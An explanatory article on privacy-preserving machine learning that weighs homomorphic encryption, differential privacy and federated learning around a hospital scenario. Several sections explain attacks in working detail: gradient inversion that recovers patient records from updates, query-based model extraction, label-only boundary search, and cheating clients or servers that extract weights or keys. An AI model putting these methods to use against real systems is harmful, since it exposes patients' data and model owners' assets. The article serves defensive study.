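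Encrypting queries probably deprives the hospital of a useful defence, query monitoring, but not a decisive one. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested monitoring on real chatbot traffic, looking for groups of accounts that were jointly copying a model. Monitoring caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, but Khilar found no usable method when the attacker's accounts made up 2.5% of the total or less. The study concerned copying chatbots, so these rates may not apply to face inversion.

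The server also can't check that a query is a genuine scan. In designs where the client computes features with a public backbone, a dishonest client can skip the backbone and encrypt arbitrary numbers in place of the features. It can then probe the hospital's small private head directly, which is easier than searching for images that would produce the same features. Wei and colleagues assume clients don't do this.

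Some designs also show the client more than an ordinary service would. In the protocol in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), the client sees intermediate activations as well as the final output. A client can use these activations to fit the weights of each short segment of the network separately, which is far easier than inferring all the weights from the final output. The paper does not claim to keep the model confidential.

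Hybrid protocols are designed to avoid this. They use homomorphic encryption for the linear layers. For each non-linear function, the server hides the intermediate values behind random masks and computes the result jointly with the client. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) showed that a client that doesn't follow the protocol can shift the hidden values during these exchanges. The server can't detect the shifts because it can't read the values either. The client can then work out the model's weights by observing how different shifts affect the final label.

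For ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, this took fewer than 50 queries per weight on average, with an average error below 0.03%. The network has about 11 million weights, so a complete copy could take around half a billion queries. That is too many for most attackers, though an earlier attack of the same kind needs less than one query per weight if the service returns scores. A client who succeeded would have white-box access and could use the stronger inversion attacks. Chen and Fan point to protocols that remain secure when a client cheats, but these take more resources to run. The attack doesn't apply when the client sends one ciphertext, receives one back and takes no part in the computation in between.

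A different problem arises when the hospital rents a server and doesn't want its owner to read the weights. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) considers an arrangement in which the hospital encrypts the weights, the clinic encrypts the scan, and nobody can decrypt the result without both keys. The server is supposed to return an encrypted diagnosis, but if its owner secretly works with the clinic, it can return the encrypted weights instead. The hospital then unknowingly helps decrypt them, because it isn't allowed to see what the ciphertext holds.

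Their solution is for the hospital to fill some of the ciphertext's slots with secret test inputs, for which it knows the right answers, and mix them in with the clinic's data. The hospital helps with the decryption only if the test answers come back correct. For a model with about 32,000 weights, Sperling and Kulkarni put the chance that a cheating server escapes detection at about 1.5 in 10²⁸, and the check takes up only 0.2% of the capacity for packing data. The check ensures that the clinic gets only the agreed scores, so it doesn't affect an attack that uses those scores.

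### Can the hospital limit what the answers reveal?

The hospital could return only the label. An ordinary service can do this with no extra computation, but with encrypted queries the clinic normally decrypts all the scores and then picks the highest. Software on the clinic's computer could hide the scores from the user, but an attacker who controls that computer and holds the key can read them anyway. The server therefore has to find the highest score while the scores are still encrypted, which is slow.

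Kanpak and colleagues found that, with four classes and one processor core, their system took 2.6 seconds to return scores and 443.1 seconds to return only the label. With a hundred classes, returning the label took 1,713.1 seconds. They estimate that moving the slowest step to a GPU would cut the four-class label time to 56.1 seconds. Returning only the label would still leave the label-only face attack possible. The smoothing defence that largely stopped that attack would be very slow under encryption, because the server would have to find the top label for every noisy copy of the image and then count the votes.

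Capping the number of queries is easier, since the server can count ciphertexts without reading them. An attacker may open many accounts, so the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests tying each user's limit to a strong proof of identity. Choosing the limit is harder. A clinic that submits 100 scans on each of 250 working days needs 25,000 queries a year. An attacker with that allowance could make only about 25 gradient estimates in a face search, but could run thousands of attribute attacks like the one on the warfarin formula. Several clients can also pool their allowances.

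The server can also easily add noise by adding random numbers to the encrypted scores. An attacker can remove much of it by repeating a query and averaging the answers. If the noise is independent, averaging 100 answers makes the error ten times smaller. An ordinary server could spot the repeats and return the same noisy answer each time, but on an encrypted service they look like unrelated queries because encryption is randomized.

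Kanpak and colleagues randomly changed some of the labels that a news classifier returned, to test whether this noise would prevent copying. At one setting, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37.2%, but a copy built from 100,000 of its answers still agreed with the original classifier 77.4% of the time. The noise is more of a problem for an honest client, who has to rely on a single answer, than for a copier who can learn from all 100,000. The researchers therefore preferred limiting queries.

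Differential privacy instead limits what the model learns from each record. The hospital can train with DP-SGD on its unencrypted scans, so the encrypted service runs no slower. The guarantee covers every score a clinic decrypts, though its usual limits remain. Zhou and colleagues add differential privacy even when training on encrypted data, because encryption doesn't limit what the finished model reveals in use.

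Some models reveal little about their training data even without differential privacy. Kanpak and colleagues ran a likelihood-ratio membership attack on linear heads they had trained on thousands of examples, and gave the attacker access to the weights. The AUC on three text tasks was between 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. But the heads that Maciazek and Allison trained on ten images often revealed a training image.

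Before a hospital offers an encrypted service, it can test whether the model's answers might expose private training data by running the best known white-box attacks on its own unencrypted model. Anyone who holds the weights can compute every answer the service would give, so a client who follows the protocol can't learn more from the answers than an attacker could learn from the weights. If the attacks recover nothing, that is some evidence that the decrypted scores are safe to release, though a stronger attack may appear later.

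## Can a network be trained on data that stays encrypted?

Encrypted queries hide the clinic's scan, but the hospital still trained its classifier on readable scans. If it trained on rented machines, the cloud company could have copied every scan. To prevent this, the hospital could encrypt its scans and diagnoses, have the server train a network on the ciphertexts, and decrypt the finished weights itself.

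### Why is training harder than inference?

In the usual form of encrypted inference, the server holds readable weights and only the input is encrypted. During training, the weights depend on the private data from the first update, so they have to stay encrypted too. The server then has to multiply ciphertexts together in every layer, which is slower than multiplying ciphertexts by readable weights.

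Each update also takes more steps than a prediction. The server runs a batch of records through the network, compares the outputs with the encrypted labels, works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, sums it over the batch and adjusts the weights. The backward pass uses each weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and swapping them inside packed ciphertexts takes many rotations. Each update starts from the weights the last one produced, so the levels used add up and the server has to bootstrap the weights repeatedly.

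The server also can't see how training is going. A developer normally watches the loss, lowers the learning rate if the loss jumps, and stops when it no longer falls. With encrypted data, the owner has to choose the learning rate, the number of updates and the interval for each polynomial in advance. The intervals are hard to choose because the weights, and so the inputs to each polynomial, change during training. Zhou and colleagues give an example with census data and a polynomial fitted to inputs between −7 and 7. After 1,080 updates, some inputs had reached −15. Six updates later, one was close to −4,000, and the calculation soon broke down.

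### What has anyone trained this way?

*ReBoot* (2025) describes the first system to train small networks of fully connected layers with CKKS and bootstrapping, without the data owner's help during training. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, did this kind of training on a graphics card. The network had 6,784 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits from 4,800 images, each shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Ten passes over the images took 2,967 seconds (about 49 minutes) on an RTX 4090. The network classified 90.35% of new digits correctly, compared with 90.41% for the same network trained without encryption.

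The same training on an ordinary processor had taken over 40 hours and 4,000 bootstrappings, so the graphics card made a large difference. But without encryption, the training takes only about two billion additions and multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.

To train larger models, researchers do less of the training under encryption. *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (Chiang, 2025) keeps a pretrained image network frozen and trains only a small four-layer network on the features it produces. It also replaces softmax with the sigmoid function, which a polynomial can approximate directly.

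Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) adapt Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with a billion weights, in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*. They use LoRA, which leaves the model's public weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Remote machines do the heavy calculations with the public weights on encrypted data, but the data owner has to take part throughout training.

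Encrypted training also works for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own decisions. A team led by the University of Technology Sydney encrypted the information the program learns from, and the user decrypts each decision locally before acting on it. The team had to redesign Adam, a popular method for adjusting weights, because it uses inverse square roots. UTS (2026) reports performance within 10% of the unencrypted version.

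These results are of limited practical use so far for a single owner. A hospital that can run a pretrained network on its own scans can also quickly train a small head on the unencrypted features. Outsourcing makes sense for models too large for the owner's computers, but nobody can yet train models that large under encryption without the owner's constant help. Encrypted training is more useful when several owners want to train one model together and none of them may see the others' data.

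### Adding noise that the server can't read

Encrypted training ends when the owner decrypts the weights. Mihara states that the graphics-card system does not protect the decrypted model from later attacks. This is why Zhou and colleagues add differential privacy.

In their scheme, the owner generates random noise in advance, encrypts it along with the data and sends both to the server. At each update, the server adds some of the encrypted noise to the encrypted gradient. After training, the server returns the encrypted model, which the owner decrypts and can release. The server could instead generate the noise under encryption, but that would be much slower.

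The expensive part is clipping. DP-SGD limits the length of each record's gradient, and on encrypted data the server can't see which gradients are too long. It has to approximate a square root, a comparison and a division for every record. Zhou and colleagues count the multiplications in a row that each update needs:

| Step | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and gradient for each record | 7 | 7 |
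| Clipping | 15 | 0 |
| Averaging over the batch | 1 | 1 |
| Adjusting the weights | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 9 |

Approximate clipping may also fail to guarantee privacy. If a gradient's length falls outside the interval on which the polynomial was fitted, the "clipped" gradient can have almost any length, and the noise may be too small to hide it.

Their alternative is to keep the weights small, so that no gradient can get too long in the first place. Instead of minimising the loss f(w), the server minimises

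f(w) − λ ln(Θ − ‖w‖²),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, Θ is a limit and λ is a small constant. As ‖w‖² approaches Θ, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity and the whole expression rises towards infinity, so training steers away from the limit. Mathematicians call such a term a barrier. The server calculates it once per update instead of once per record, and can do so alongside the gradient, so it adds nothing to the depth.

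The model is logistic regression, in which a record's gradient is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability, y is the true answer (0 or 1) and x is the record. Since p lies between 0 and 1, p − y is at most 1 in size. If the record has 100 attributes, each between −1 and 1, its gradient can't be longer than √100, or 10. The polynomial that replaces p keeps the gradient within this limit, apart from a small known error, as long as the polynomial's input stays within the interval. The barrier almost always keeps it there, and δ accounts for the rare exceptions. The owner can then calculate how much noise the guarantee requires, without any clipping.

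Zhou and colleagues trained two encrypted logistic regression models, one to tell a handwritten 3 from an 8 and one to predict which credit-card customers would default. Such models have about one weight per attribute, so even the digit model, trained on compressed images, had fewer than 800 weights. Each update used about 100 records, with ε set at 1 and δ at 0.00001.

Ordinary private training on unencrypted digits reached 95.79% accuracy. The encrypted model without clipping reached 93.97%, a drop of 1.82 percentage points, which was the largest in any comparison. An encrypted model with clipping reached 93.77%, so removing the clipping doesn't explain the drop. A simpler method that adds all the noise to the finished weights reached 73.87%.

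At 128-bit security and with 50 processor threads, each update for the digit model took 350 seconds instead of 1,814. The saving was larger with 10 threads, which is the source of the "up to 15-fold" figure in the University of Maryland's *Advancing Practical Privacy for Machine Learning*. At 350 seconds each, 100 updates would still take nearly ten hours. The privacy proof also applies only to convex problems such as logistic regression, where the loss has a single valley. Zhou and colleagues leave neural networks, whose loss has many valleys, to future work.

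Encryption prevents the cloud company from learning anything from the scans while it trains the model, but a clinic that receives the decrypted model might still recover some of them. Differential privacy makes the model safer to hand out, but without encryption the cloud company reads every scan during training. A hospital that trains on its own computers doesn't need to hide the scans from a cloud company, so it needs only differential privacy.

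### What an update reveals

Several hospitals can also train a model together without encrypting their records, by keeping the records on their own computers. In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to each hospital. Each hospital calculates how its records would change the weights and returns only that update. The server averages the updates, adjusts the model and starts another round. In the simplest version, FedSGD, the update is the gradient for one batch of records. In FedAvg, each hospital takes several training steps before it sends its update.

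An update can contain the records themselves. Take one unit in the first layer of a network, which receives the record x directly. It computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

where the w's are its weights and b is a constant called the bias. Let e be the unit's error, meaning how fast the loss L changes as z changes. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂w_k = e · x_k and ∂L/∂b = e.

The gradient for each weight is the error times one entry of the record, x_k, and the gradient for the bias is the error alone, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x_k. Suppose a hospital sends weight gradients of −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20, and a bias gradient of −0.4. The server divides each weight gradient by −0.4 and gets 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, which is the patient's record. This is the simplest form of gradient inversion, and it requires no search and no prior knowledge about patients.

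Recovering a record from a batch is harder because the gradients are added together. If a second record (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) produces an error of 0.1 in the same unit, the summed gradients are −0.02, −0.33 and −0.19 for the weights and −0.3 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives 0.07, 1.1 and 0.63, which matches neither patient.

ReLU networks give the attacker a way around this. A ReLU unit outputs 0 for some records, and those records add nothing to its gradient. If only one record in the batch activates a unit, division recovers that record exactly. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends this to some units that more than one record activates. The server knows the model, so once it has recovered a record, it can calculate what that record contributed to every other unit's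 gradient and subtract it. If two records activated a unit, subtracting one record's contribution leaves only the other's, so the server can recover that record too.

With this method, a semi-honest server recovered 94% to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128 from a single FedSGD round. A dishonest server that tampered with the model before sending it out could recover more than 90% of the examples in batches of several hundred on many datasets. An earlier attack that also tampered with the model had recovered only about half of a batch of 100.

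### Do the attacks work on realistic networks?

This method needs a network whose first layer is fully connected and uses ReLU. *SPEAR++* (2025) also exploits linear layers with ReLU, and handles batches ten times larger than its predecessor. Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights to every patch of the image, so the simple division doesn't work.

For these networks, attackers search for an image that would have produced the observed update:

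x̂ = argmin over x of [ 1 − cos(g(x), g*) + λ · TV(x) ].

Here g* is the gradient the hospital sent and g(x) is the gradient a trial image x would produce. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and TV penalises speckled images. The attacker starts with noise and adjusts the pixels step by step, much as in model inversion. But this search tries to match the gradient from one particular batch, so when it succeeds, it recovers actual records. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), researchers have extended such attacks from single images to large batches, to updates collected over many rounds and to text.

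Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that the demonstrations give an exaggerated impression because many used simplified networks or training conditions. They attacked modern image classifiers and three object detectors, assuming a semi-honest server that already knew the correct labels. They concluded that an attacker is unlikely to recover images from modern networks set up for good performance, even when the batch contains a single image. One detector, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable only when participants trained it with its normalisation layers in inference mode.

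A failed attack may only mean that the search got stuck, so the researchers also tested whether there was anything to find. They moved in a straight line from a blank image to the true one, checking at each step whether moving toward the true image improved the match more than moving in random directions. For YOLOv8-nano, the differences were too small to detect in ordinary single-precision arithmetic, which made a vulnerable network look safe.

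Valadi and colleagues did not test attackers who have a generator trained on similar images, or servers that tamper with the model. Some attacks that use such a generator have recovered detailed photographs from modern networks. Valadi and colleagues also tested only images, whereas hospitals often train on tables of ages, diagnoses and laboratory values. A network for such tables commonly starts with a fully connected layer, which Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi exploit. Their semi-honest attack recovered a complete batch of 64 records from a table. The hospital's chest scans are therefore probably much safer in federated learning than its patient tables.

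This uncertainty has affected at least one real project. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the updates could let one provider reconstruct the other's private information, and the providers didn't extend the pilot. Valadi and colleagues note that the regulator has since become more favourable to federated learning, as long as participants assess the risks properly.

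### Adding up updates without reading them

The server needs only the average of the updates, so it doesn't have to read any single one. Each hospital can encrypt its update, the server can add the ciphertexts, and the hospitals can decrypt the total. Homomorphic encryption suits this well because addition takes less computation than its other operations, and the hospitals train on unencrypted data. Other forms of secure aggregation hide the updates with random masks that cancel out in the total.

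If all the hospitals share one secret key, the server needs only one hospital's help to read everybody's updates. A joint key is safer because each hospital holds a share, and all of them must take part to decrypt anything.

How much encryption hinders training depends on how the records are divided. *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (Yüksel, 2026) measured this on 21,799 public heart recordings from 18,869 patients, split to imitate separate institutions.

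| What each institution holds | Extra computation from CKKS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients, same measurements | 30% | 97.8% |
| Same patients, different measurements | 456% | 99.9% |
| Different patients, plus one institution with heart-recording data on all of them | 58% | 98.2% |
| A similar mixture, in which that institution also runs the server and holds the outcomes | 1,200% | 97.1% |

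Each hospital can calculate its whole update on readable data and encrypt only the result if it has complete records of its own patients. If two institutions each have half of a patient's measurements, neither can make a prediction alone, so they have to combine intermediate results under encryption during training. This probably explains most of the extra computation. An overhead of 1,200% means 13 times as much computation as without encryption.

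A model trained on all the data in one place, without encryption, was 98.5% accurate, so encryption did little harm to accuracy. The differences between the rows are less informative, since each split is a somewhat different learning problem. Help Net Security's *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* points out that real hospitals have messier data and networks than simulated ones, which tends to raise costs.

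### What the total still reveals

Suppose three hospitals send encrypted updates of 4, 7 and 1 for some weight. The server adds the ciphertexts, and the hospitals decrypt the total, 12. If the first two share their updates with each other, they can subtract 4 and 7 from the total and learn that the third sent 1. Doing this for every weight gives them the third hospital's whole update, on which they can then run gradient inversion. However many participants there are, all but one can collude to recover the last one's update. With only two, as in the Swedish pilot, each can find the other's update without colluding, by subtracting its own from the total.

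The total can also leak records without subtraction. In FedSGD, the average of three hospitals' gradients is the gradient of one larger batch. If each hospital contributes 16 records, anyone who sees the decrypted average can attack it as a batch of 48, well within the range that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack can handle on a suitable network. Encrypted aggregation hides which hospital a recovered record came from, but a name or rare diagnosis in the record can still identify the patient.

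One response is to add noise to each update before sending it, with or without encryption. But then noise enters the model in every round, and training continues from the damaged model. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the model encrypted throughout training. Each participant receives an encrypted model, trains it on its own unencrypted records, and returns an encrypted result that it can't read. The server adds noise only at the end, just before the participants jointly decrypt the model.

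Nobody can check an encrypted model to decide when to stop training or to see whether one participant's poor data is making it worse. The server can therefore copy the model during training and add noise to the copy, which the participants then decrypt and inspect. Training continues from the original, so the added noise doesn't affect it.

The researchers tested this on handwriting from 100 people, each acting as a separate participant, with five chosen at random in each of 500 rounds. The final model had a test loss of 1.09 (lower is better), compared with 2.37 when participants added noise to every update. The estimated ε was also lower, at 4.32 instead of 7.26, partly because colluding participants no longer see the target's update from each round, only a noisy average at the end. With less noise and an inspection after every round, the estimate was 8.43, compared with 9.13 for noise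 in every update.

These values of ε are estimated from how well a particular attack did, so they don't guarantee protection against a better one. Yıldırım and colleagues simulated the encryption because the estimates required 4,000 complete training runs. An earlier system they cite took up to a week to train one small image network under encryption.

Their main analysis assumes that the server doesn't collude with the participants. A colluding server can reveal the noise it added, and the other participants can subtract that noise and their own contributions to isolate the honest participant's. To limit this, the researchers propose that all 100 participants, including those who didn't train in that round, send encrypted noise for every release. The other 99 can still remove their own noise, but not the honest participant's. The remaining noise is about a tenth as wide as the noise an honest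 server would add.

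## Does keeping the trained model encrypted stop the attacks?

Encrypting the clinics' queries leaves the classifier's weights readable on the cloud company's server, and the strongest attacks on the training scans need only the weights. The hospital could encrypt the weights instead, so that neither the cloud company nor a thief who copied its disks could use them.

Maciazek and Allison's own attack had recovered training images from the weights of classifier heads trained on ten pictures, and DP-SGD had stopped it only by making the classifiers much less accurate. In October 2025, they and a third author, Bourne, proposed encrypting part of the model instead of the input, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The owner encrypts the weights of the fine-tuned part and keeps the key, while the input and the public backbone stay readable. Because those weights are encrypted, the outputs of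 the fine-tuned part are encrypted too. The aim is to stop all reconstruction attacks on the fine-tuning data, whatever their method.

### Why is it cheap to encrypt only the last layer?

The server runs the backbone on unencrypted numbers at ordinary speed and gets a list of features. In a linear head, each class's score is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. If the encrypted weights are 2 and 3 and the unencrypted features are 4 and 1, the server multiplies the first ciphertext by 4, adds the second and gets an encryption of the weighted sum, 11. The calculation needs no bootstrapping, polynomial approximations or products of two ciphertexts.

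Kanpak and colleagues measured 5.4 milliseconds for this step, using a head over 768 features. Accuracy shouldn't suffer either, because the server does the same arithmetic as it would without encryption. In a harder test, with the features encrypted as well, all 32 answers from one of their heads matched the unencrypted ones.

Chou, Beal and colleagues had used a similar split to protect queries in *Delegated Feature Extraction for Encrypted Inference*. To limit the overhead of encryption, which grows with the network's depth, the client ran the pretrained layers itself and the server used encryption only for the fine-tuned ones. Encrypting weights near the start of a network would lose this advantage, because every value after them would be a ciphertext and the server would need a polynomial for every later non-linear function. Even a small head with a hidden layer, like the one in Maciazek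 and Allison's face experiment, needs at least one such polynomial.

The client that supplies the input can also run the encrypted model. *EP-HDC* (Park, Quan and Lee, 2025) does this with a simple classifier that turns each input into a list of several thousand numbers. The model's owner trains it by averaging the lists for each class's examples, and the classifier gives a new input the label of the average it most resembles. These averages are computed directly from the training examples, so the owner has reason to hide them. The owner encrypts the averages and sends them to the client, which compares them with its unencrypted input and returns encrypted scores for the owner to decrypt.

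The owner encrypts a few averages once, and the client no longer has to encrypt every query. In an earlier design for large batches, encryption took about 95% of the client's running time. Park and colleagues report 612 times the throughput of the previous best encrypted system of this kind, without loss of accuracy. But the classifier is much weaker than a deep network on difficult tasks, and the gain depends on having many inputs to process together.

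### Does it stop every reconstruction attack?

Secure encryption stops attacks by anyone who has only the ciphertexts. Suppose a program could reconstruct a training scan from the encrypted weights. A tester could run it on the real ciphertexts and on encryptions of zeros, which contain no information about the scans. If the program did better on the real ciphertexts, the tester could use it to tell the two apart, which semantic security rules out. This argument also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only while the attacker can't decrypt.

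The key holder can decrypt the weights and run any white-box attack. This doesn't matter if only the hospital that collected the scans holds the key, since it already has them. But if the hospital gives the key to a clinic so that the clinic can read its own results, the risk is serious, because the clinic could then try to recover the scans.

The hospital could keep the key, decrypt each result and pass it to the clinic. The clinic would then have black-box access to the model, and it can compute the features of any image with the public backbone. It could therefore copy a linear head, much as a client could copy the laboratory's biomarker model. Copying a head with 768 weights and a constant for each class takes 769 suitable queries. The clinic could then run Maciazek and Allison's reconstruction attack on the copy.

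A dishonest clinic that runs the encrypted model itself may be able to get the model's weights more directly. It can send the hospital an encrypted weight instead of a score, after adding a random number so that the hospital doesn't recognise it. When the hospital returns the decrypted value, the clinic subtracts the random number to get the weight. Park and colleagues exclude this kind of cheating by assuming that the client, here the clinic, does its computation honestly.

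Even if the hospital never passes on a result, it presumably acts on the results, and other people may see what it does. If it calls back every patient whose scan the classifier flags, a patient who gets a call has learned the label. Someone who could submit many scans and watch for calls would have label-only access, although no one outside the hospital had decrypted anything.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the data used to train the backbone. Maciazek and Allison say they aren't concerned with reconstructing that data, which is reasonable when the backbone is trained on public images. In their face experiment, though, the backbone was trained on 200,000 photographs from the same celebrity collection as the heads' training images. If a hospital pretrained a backbone on its own patients' scans and then encrypted only the head, those scans would remain open to white-box attacks.

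### A key that no single hospital holds

Protecting patient records is harder when several hospitals train a model together, because whoever holds the key could use the model to attack the others' records. Threshold decryption divides the key so that only a large enough group, called a quorum, can decrypt.

The toy scheme from earlier, with the secret key (3, 5), can show how. Let one hospital hold (1, 7) and another hold (2, −2), which add up to the key. To decrypt the ciphertext a = (27, 15), b = 3, each multiplies a by its own share:

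27×1 + 15×7 = 132

27×2 + 15×(−2) = 24

They add the results and subtract the total from b, which gives 3 − 156 = −153, or 49 modulo 101. This rounds to 5 after division by 10, just as it did with the whole key. (Real systems also generate the shares so that nobody ever has the complete key.)

The hospitals can't safely send 132 and 24 as they are. After two decryptions, anyone who saw the first hospital's results would have two equations in its two secret numbers. Each hospital therefore adds random noise, a step called smudging. If both add 1, the answer becomes 47 instead of 49, which still rounds to 5.

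Kanpak and colleagues built HE-OFT, which uses threshold CKKS to train and serve a classifier that no party ever decrypts. A group of hospitals would use HE-OFT as follows.

1. The hospitals generate a joint public key and evaluation keys. Each keeps its own share of the secret key.
2. Each hospital trains a head on its own readable scans, starting from the same public weights. It also trains an adapter, a small set of changes to the public backbone, and keeps that to itself.
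3. It calculates how far each weight in the head has moved from its starting value. It multiplies the changes for each class by the number of examples it has of that class, encrypts the products and the counts, and uploads them once.
4. The server adds up the uploads and divides by the total counts, all under encryption. The result is an encrypted shared head.
5. The hospitals test, also under encryption, whether the shared head works better with the plain backbone or with each hospital's own adapter. They decrypt only the answer to that question.
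6. To classify a new scan, a hospital computes its features and sends them encrypted. The server applies the shared head and finds the highest-scoring label under encryption. A quorum then converts this ciphertext into one that only the asking hospital can read.

For each weight belonging to class c, the combined value in step 4 is

θ_c = θ₀ + Σⱼ n_{j,c} Δ_{j,c} / Σⱼ n_{j,c},

where θ₀ is the starting value, n_{j,c} is the number of examples of class c at hospital j, and Δ_{j,c} is the change in that hospital's weight. If one hospital has 90 pneumonia scans and a change of 0.2, and another has 10 and a change of 0.6, the combined change is (18 + 6)/100 = 0.24. A hospital that has never seen a disease has no influence on the weights for it. The total counts stay encrypted because otherwise all the hospitals but one could subtract their own counts and learn how many cases of each disease the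 last one had.

Each participant uploads only once to limit membership attacks. Kanpak and colleagues cite an earlier attack that, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, identified 25.3% of members when it combined a participant's updates from many rounds, but only 0.18% from a single snapshot.

### What do accuracy and secrecy cost?

The researchers tested HE-OFT on four text tasks and one image task. They divided the data among ten clients so unevenly that each had many examples of a few classes and almost none of the rest. The table compares HE-OFT with a client training alone, with a version in which the clients also combine their adapters and everyone receives the decrypted model, and with ordinary training on all the data in one place.

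| Task | Classes | One client alone | HE-OFT | Model disclosed to all | All data in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 4 | 48% | 67% | 74% | 92% |
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 40% | 61% | 71% | 97% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 45% | 79% | 93% | 99% |
| Banking77 (bank customers' requests) | 77 | 25% | 69% | 76% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 20% | 76% | 78% | 89% |

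HE-OFT keeps 85% to 96% of the disclosed model's accuracy. On every task except DBpedia, dividing the data among clients loses more accuracy than keeping the model secret. The AG-News figure is uncertain because in one of the three random divisions of the data, three clients had too few examples to train.

During the preparations, choosing between the two arrangements in step 5 took 400 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of traffic with five clients and four classes. With 20 clients and 100 classes, it took nearly two hours and 145 gigabytes, though the clients do this only once.

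Each query then needs only about 14 megabytes of traffic with ten clients, but returning a label takes minutes, almost all of it spent on bootstrapping. Even with bootstrapping on a GPU, the researchers estimate that a label would take about a minute with four classes and 255 seconds with a hundred. In the version they built, all ten clients have to contribute to each answer, so if one hospital's computer failed, the service would stop for everybody. Requiring fewer clients would avoid that, but it would also let a smaller group decrypt the model.

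### Copying the head from its labels

Returning scores would be much faster, but an attacker could then recover the head from 769 answers. With labels alone, an attacker can look for the boundaries between classes. The attacker starts with two lists of features that get different labels, queries the point halfway between them, keeps whichever half still has different labels at its ends, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the position of the boundary to about a thousandth of the original distance. For a linear head, the boundary between two classes is flat, so enough points found this way determine it.

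An attacker can also fit a copy directly to a large set of labelled queries. Kanpak and colleagues needed about 12,000 to 200,000 labels to get a copy that agreed with the original 90% of the time, which is 16 to 260 times the number of answers that would be enough with scores. They estimated that the attack takes three to five queries for each weight in the head, so a head with fewer classes takes fewer queries to copy. Randomly giving wrong answers increases the number of queries needed only modestly.

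The encrypted model's slow answers also provide some protection. On one processor core, 769 queries that return scores would take about half an hour, while 12,000 queries that return labels would take two months. At the estimated GPU speed, the label queries would take about eight days.

It is therefore important to limit queries, and the limit has to allow for collusion. If nine of the ten hospitals pool their answers, they will have the 12,000 they need once each has received about 1,300. A hospital that classifies 100 scans a day would reach that number in under three weeks.

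A copy revealed very little about the training records in the researchers' tests. Their membership attack failed against a copy made from 200,000 labels, as it had against the head itself. They also looked for the leak that helps gradient inversion. When only one client has examples of a class, dividing the changes in that class's weights by the change in its constant gives a weighted average of that client's features. The result pointed only weakly towards real examples and didn't identify a record or even a class.

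The disclosed model leaked more, with the membership attack reaching an AUC of 0.69 on CIFAR-100 and 0.58 on Banking77. Tests of the secret head included Banking77 but not CIFAR-100, where the disclosed model had leaked most.

Kanpak and colleagues also cite a reconstruction attack that fails on linear heads. This doesn't make every linear head safe, because Maciazek and Allison's heads for digits and for animals and vehicles, trained on ten images each, were also single layers. For a group of hospitals with only a few cases of a rare disease, a copied head could be a serious leak.

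### Why must the server be honest?

The security proof for HE-OFT assumes the server follows the protocol, but holds even if the server shares everything it sees with any group of clients too small to decrypt. A server that broke the protocol could give the quorum an encrypted piece of the head in place of an encrypted label, and the quorum would convert it for a client working with the server. With four classes, the entire head fits in one ciphertext, so a single false request could reveal all of it.

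The other clients can't refuse, because they can't tell the two ciphertexts apart. If they could, the encryption wouldn't be semantically secure. Kanpak and colleagues prove that this problem affects every protocol in which clients help decrypt whatever the server presents. Sperling and Kulkarni's secret test inputs address a similar problem, but they require a model owner who knows the right answers, and here nobody has the unencrypted model.

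Another party could check the server's calculation by repeating it and confirming that it produces an identical ciphertext. This requires running the slow calculation twice for every query, and it reveals to the checker who sent the query. The server could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the right calculation, but HE-OFT includes neither safeguard.

Dishonest clients are a smaller problem, as long as each client commits to its contribution to the joint public key before seeing the others'. Otherwise the last client to contribute could cancel out the other contributions, and it alone could then decrypt data encrypted under the joint key.

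The proof also assumes more smudging noise than the researchers' implementation adds. A client with access to the server's ciphertexts could send the same query about 500,000 times, average out the noise and recover the secret key. Kanpak and colleagues recommend rejecting repeated queries and adding far more noise, which wouldn't slow the service or change its labels. These changes would make this attack impractical, but the noise would still be less than the proof assumes.

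### Who could use these designs?

A hospital working alone gains little from encrypting a head. If it can run the backbone on its own computers, it can run the head there too, since the head takes only a few thousand multiplications. If it rents a server to run the backbone, the server's operator can see every new patient's scan. Encrypted weights make more sense when the owner has to run a model on other people's machines, those people may see the inputs anyway, and the owner keeps the results. For example, a company might put an encrypted fault detector on cameras in its customers' factories and decrypt the results at its own offices.

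Park and colleagues suggest face recognition for logging in, where the user's device compares a private photograph with encrypted templates and sends back only an encrypted score. But an impostor who controls the device can add a large number to the score without decrypting it. The service would need proof that the device had computed the score correctly.

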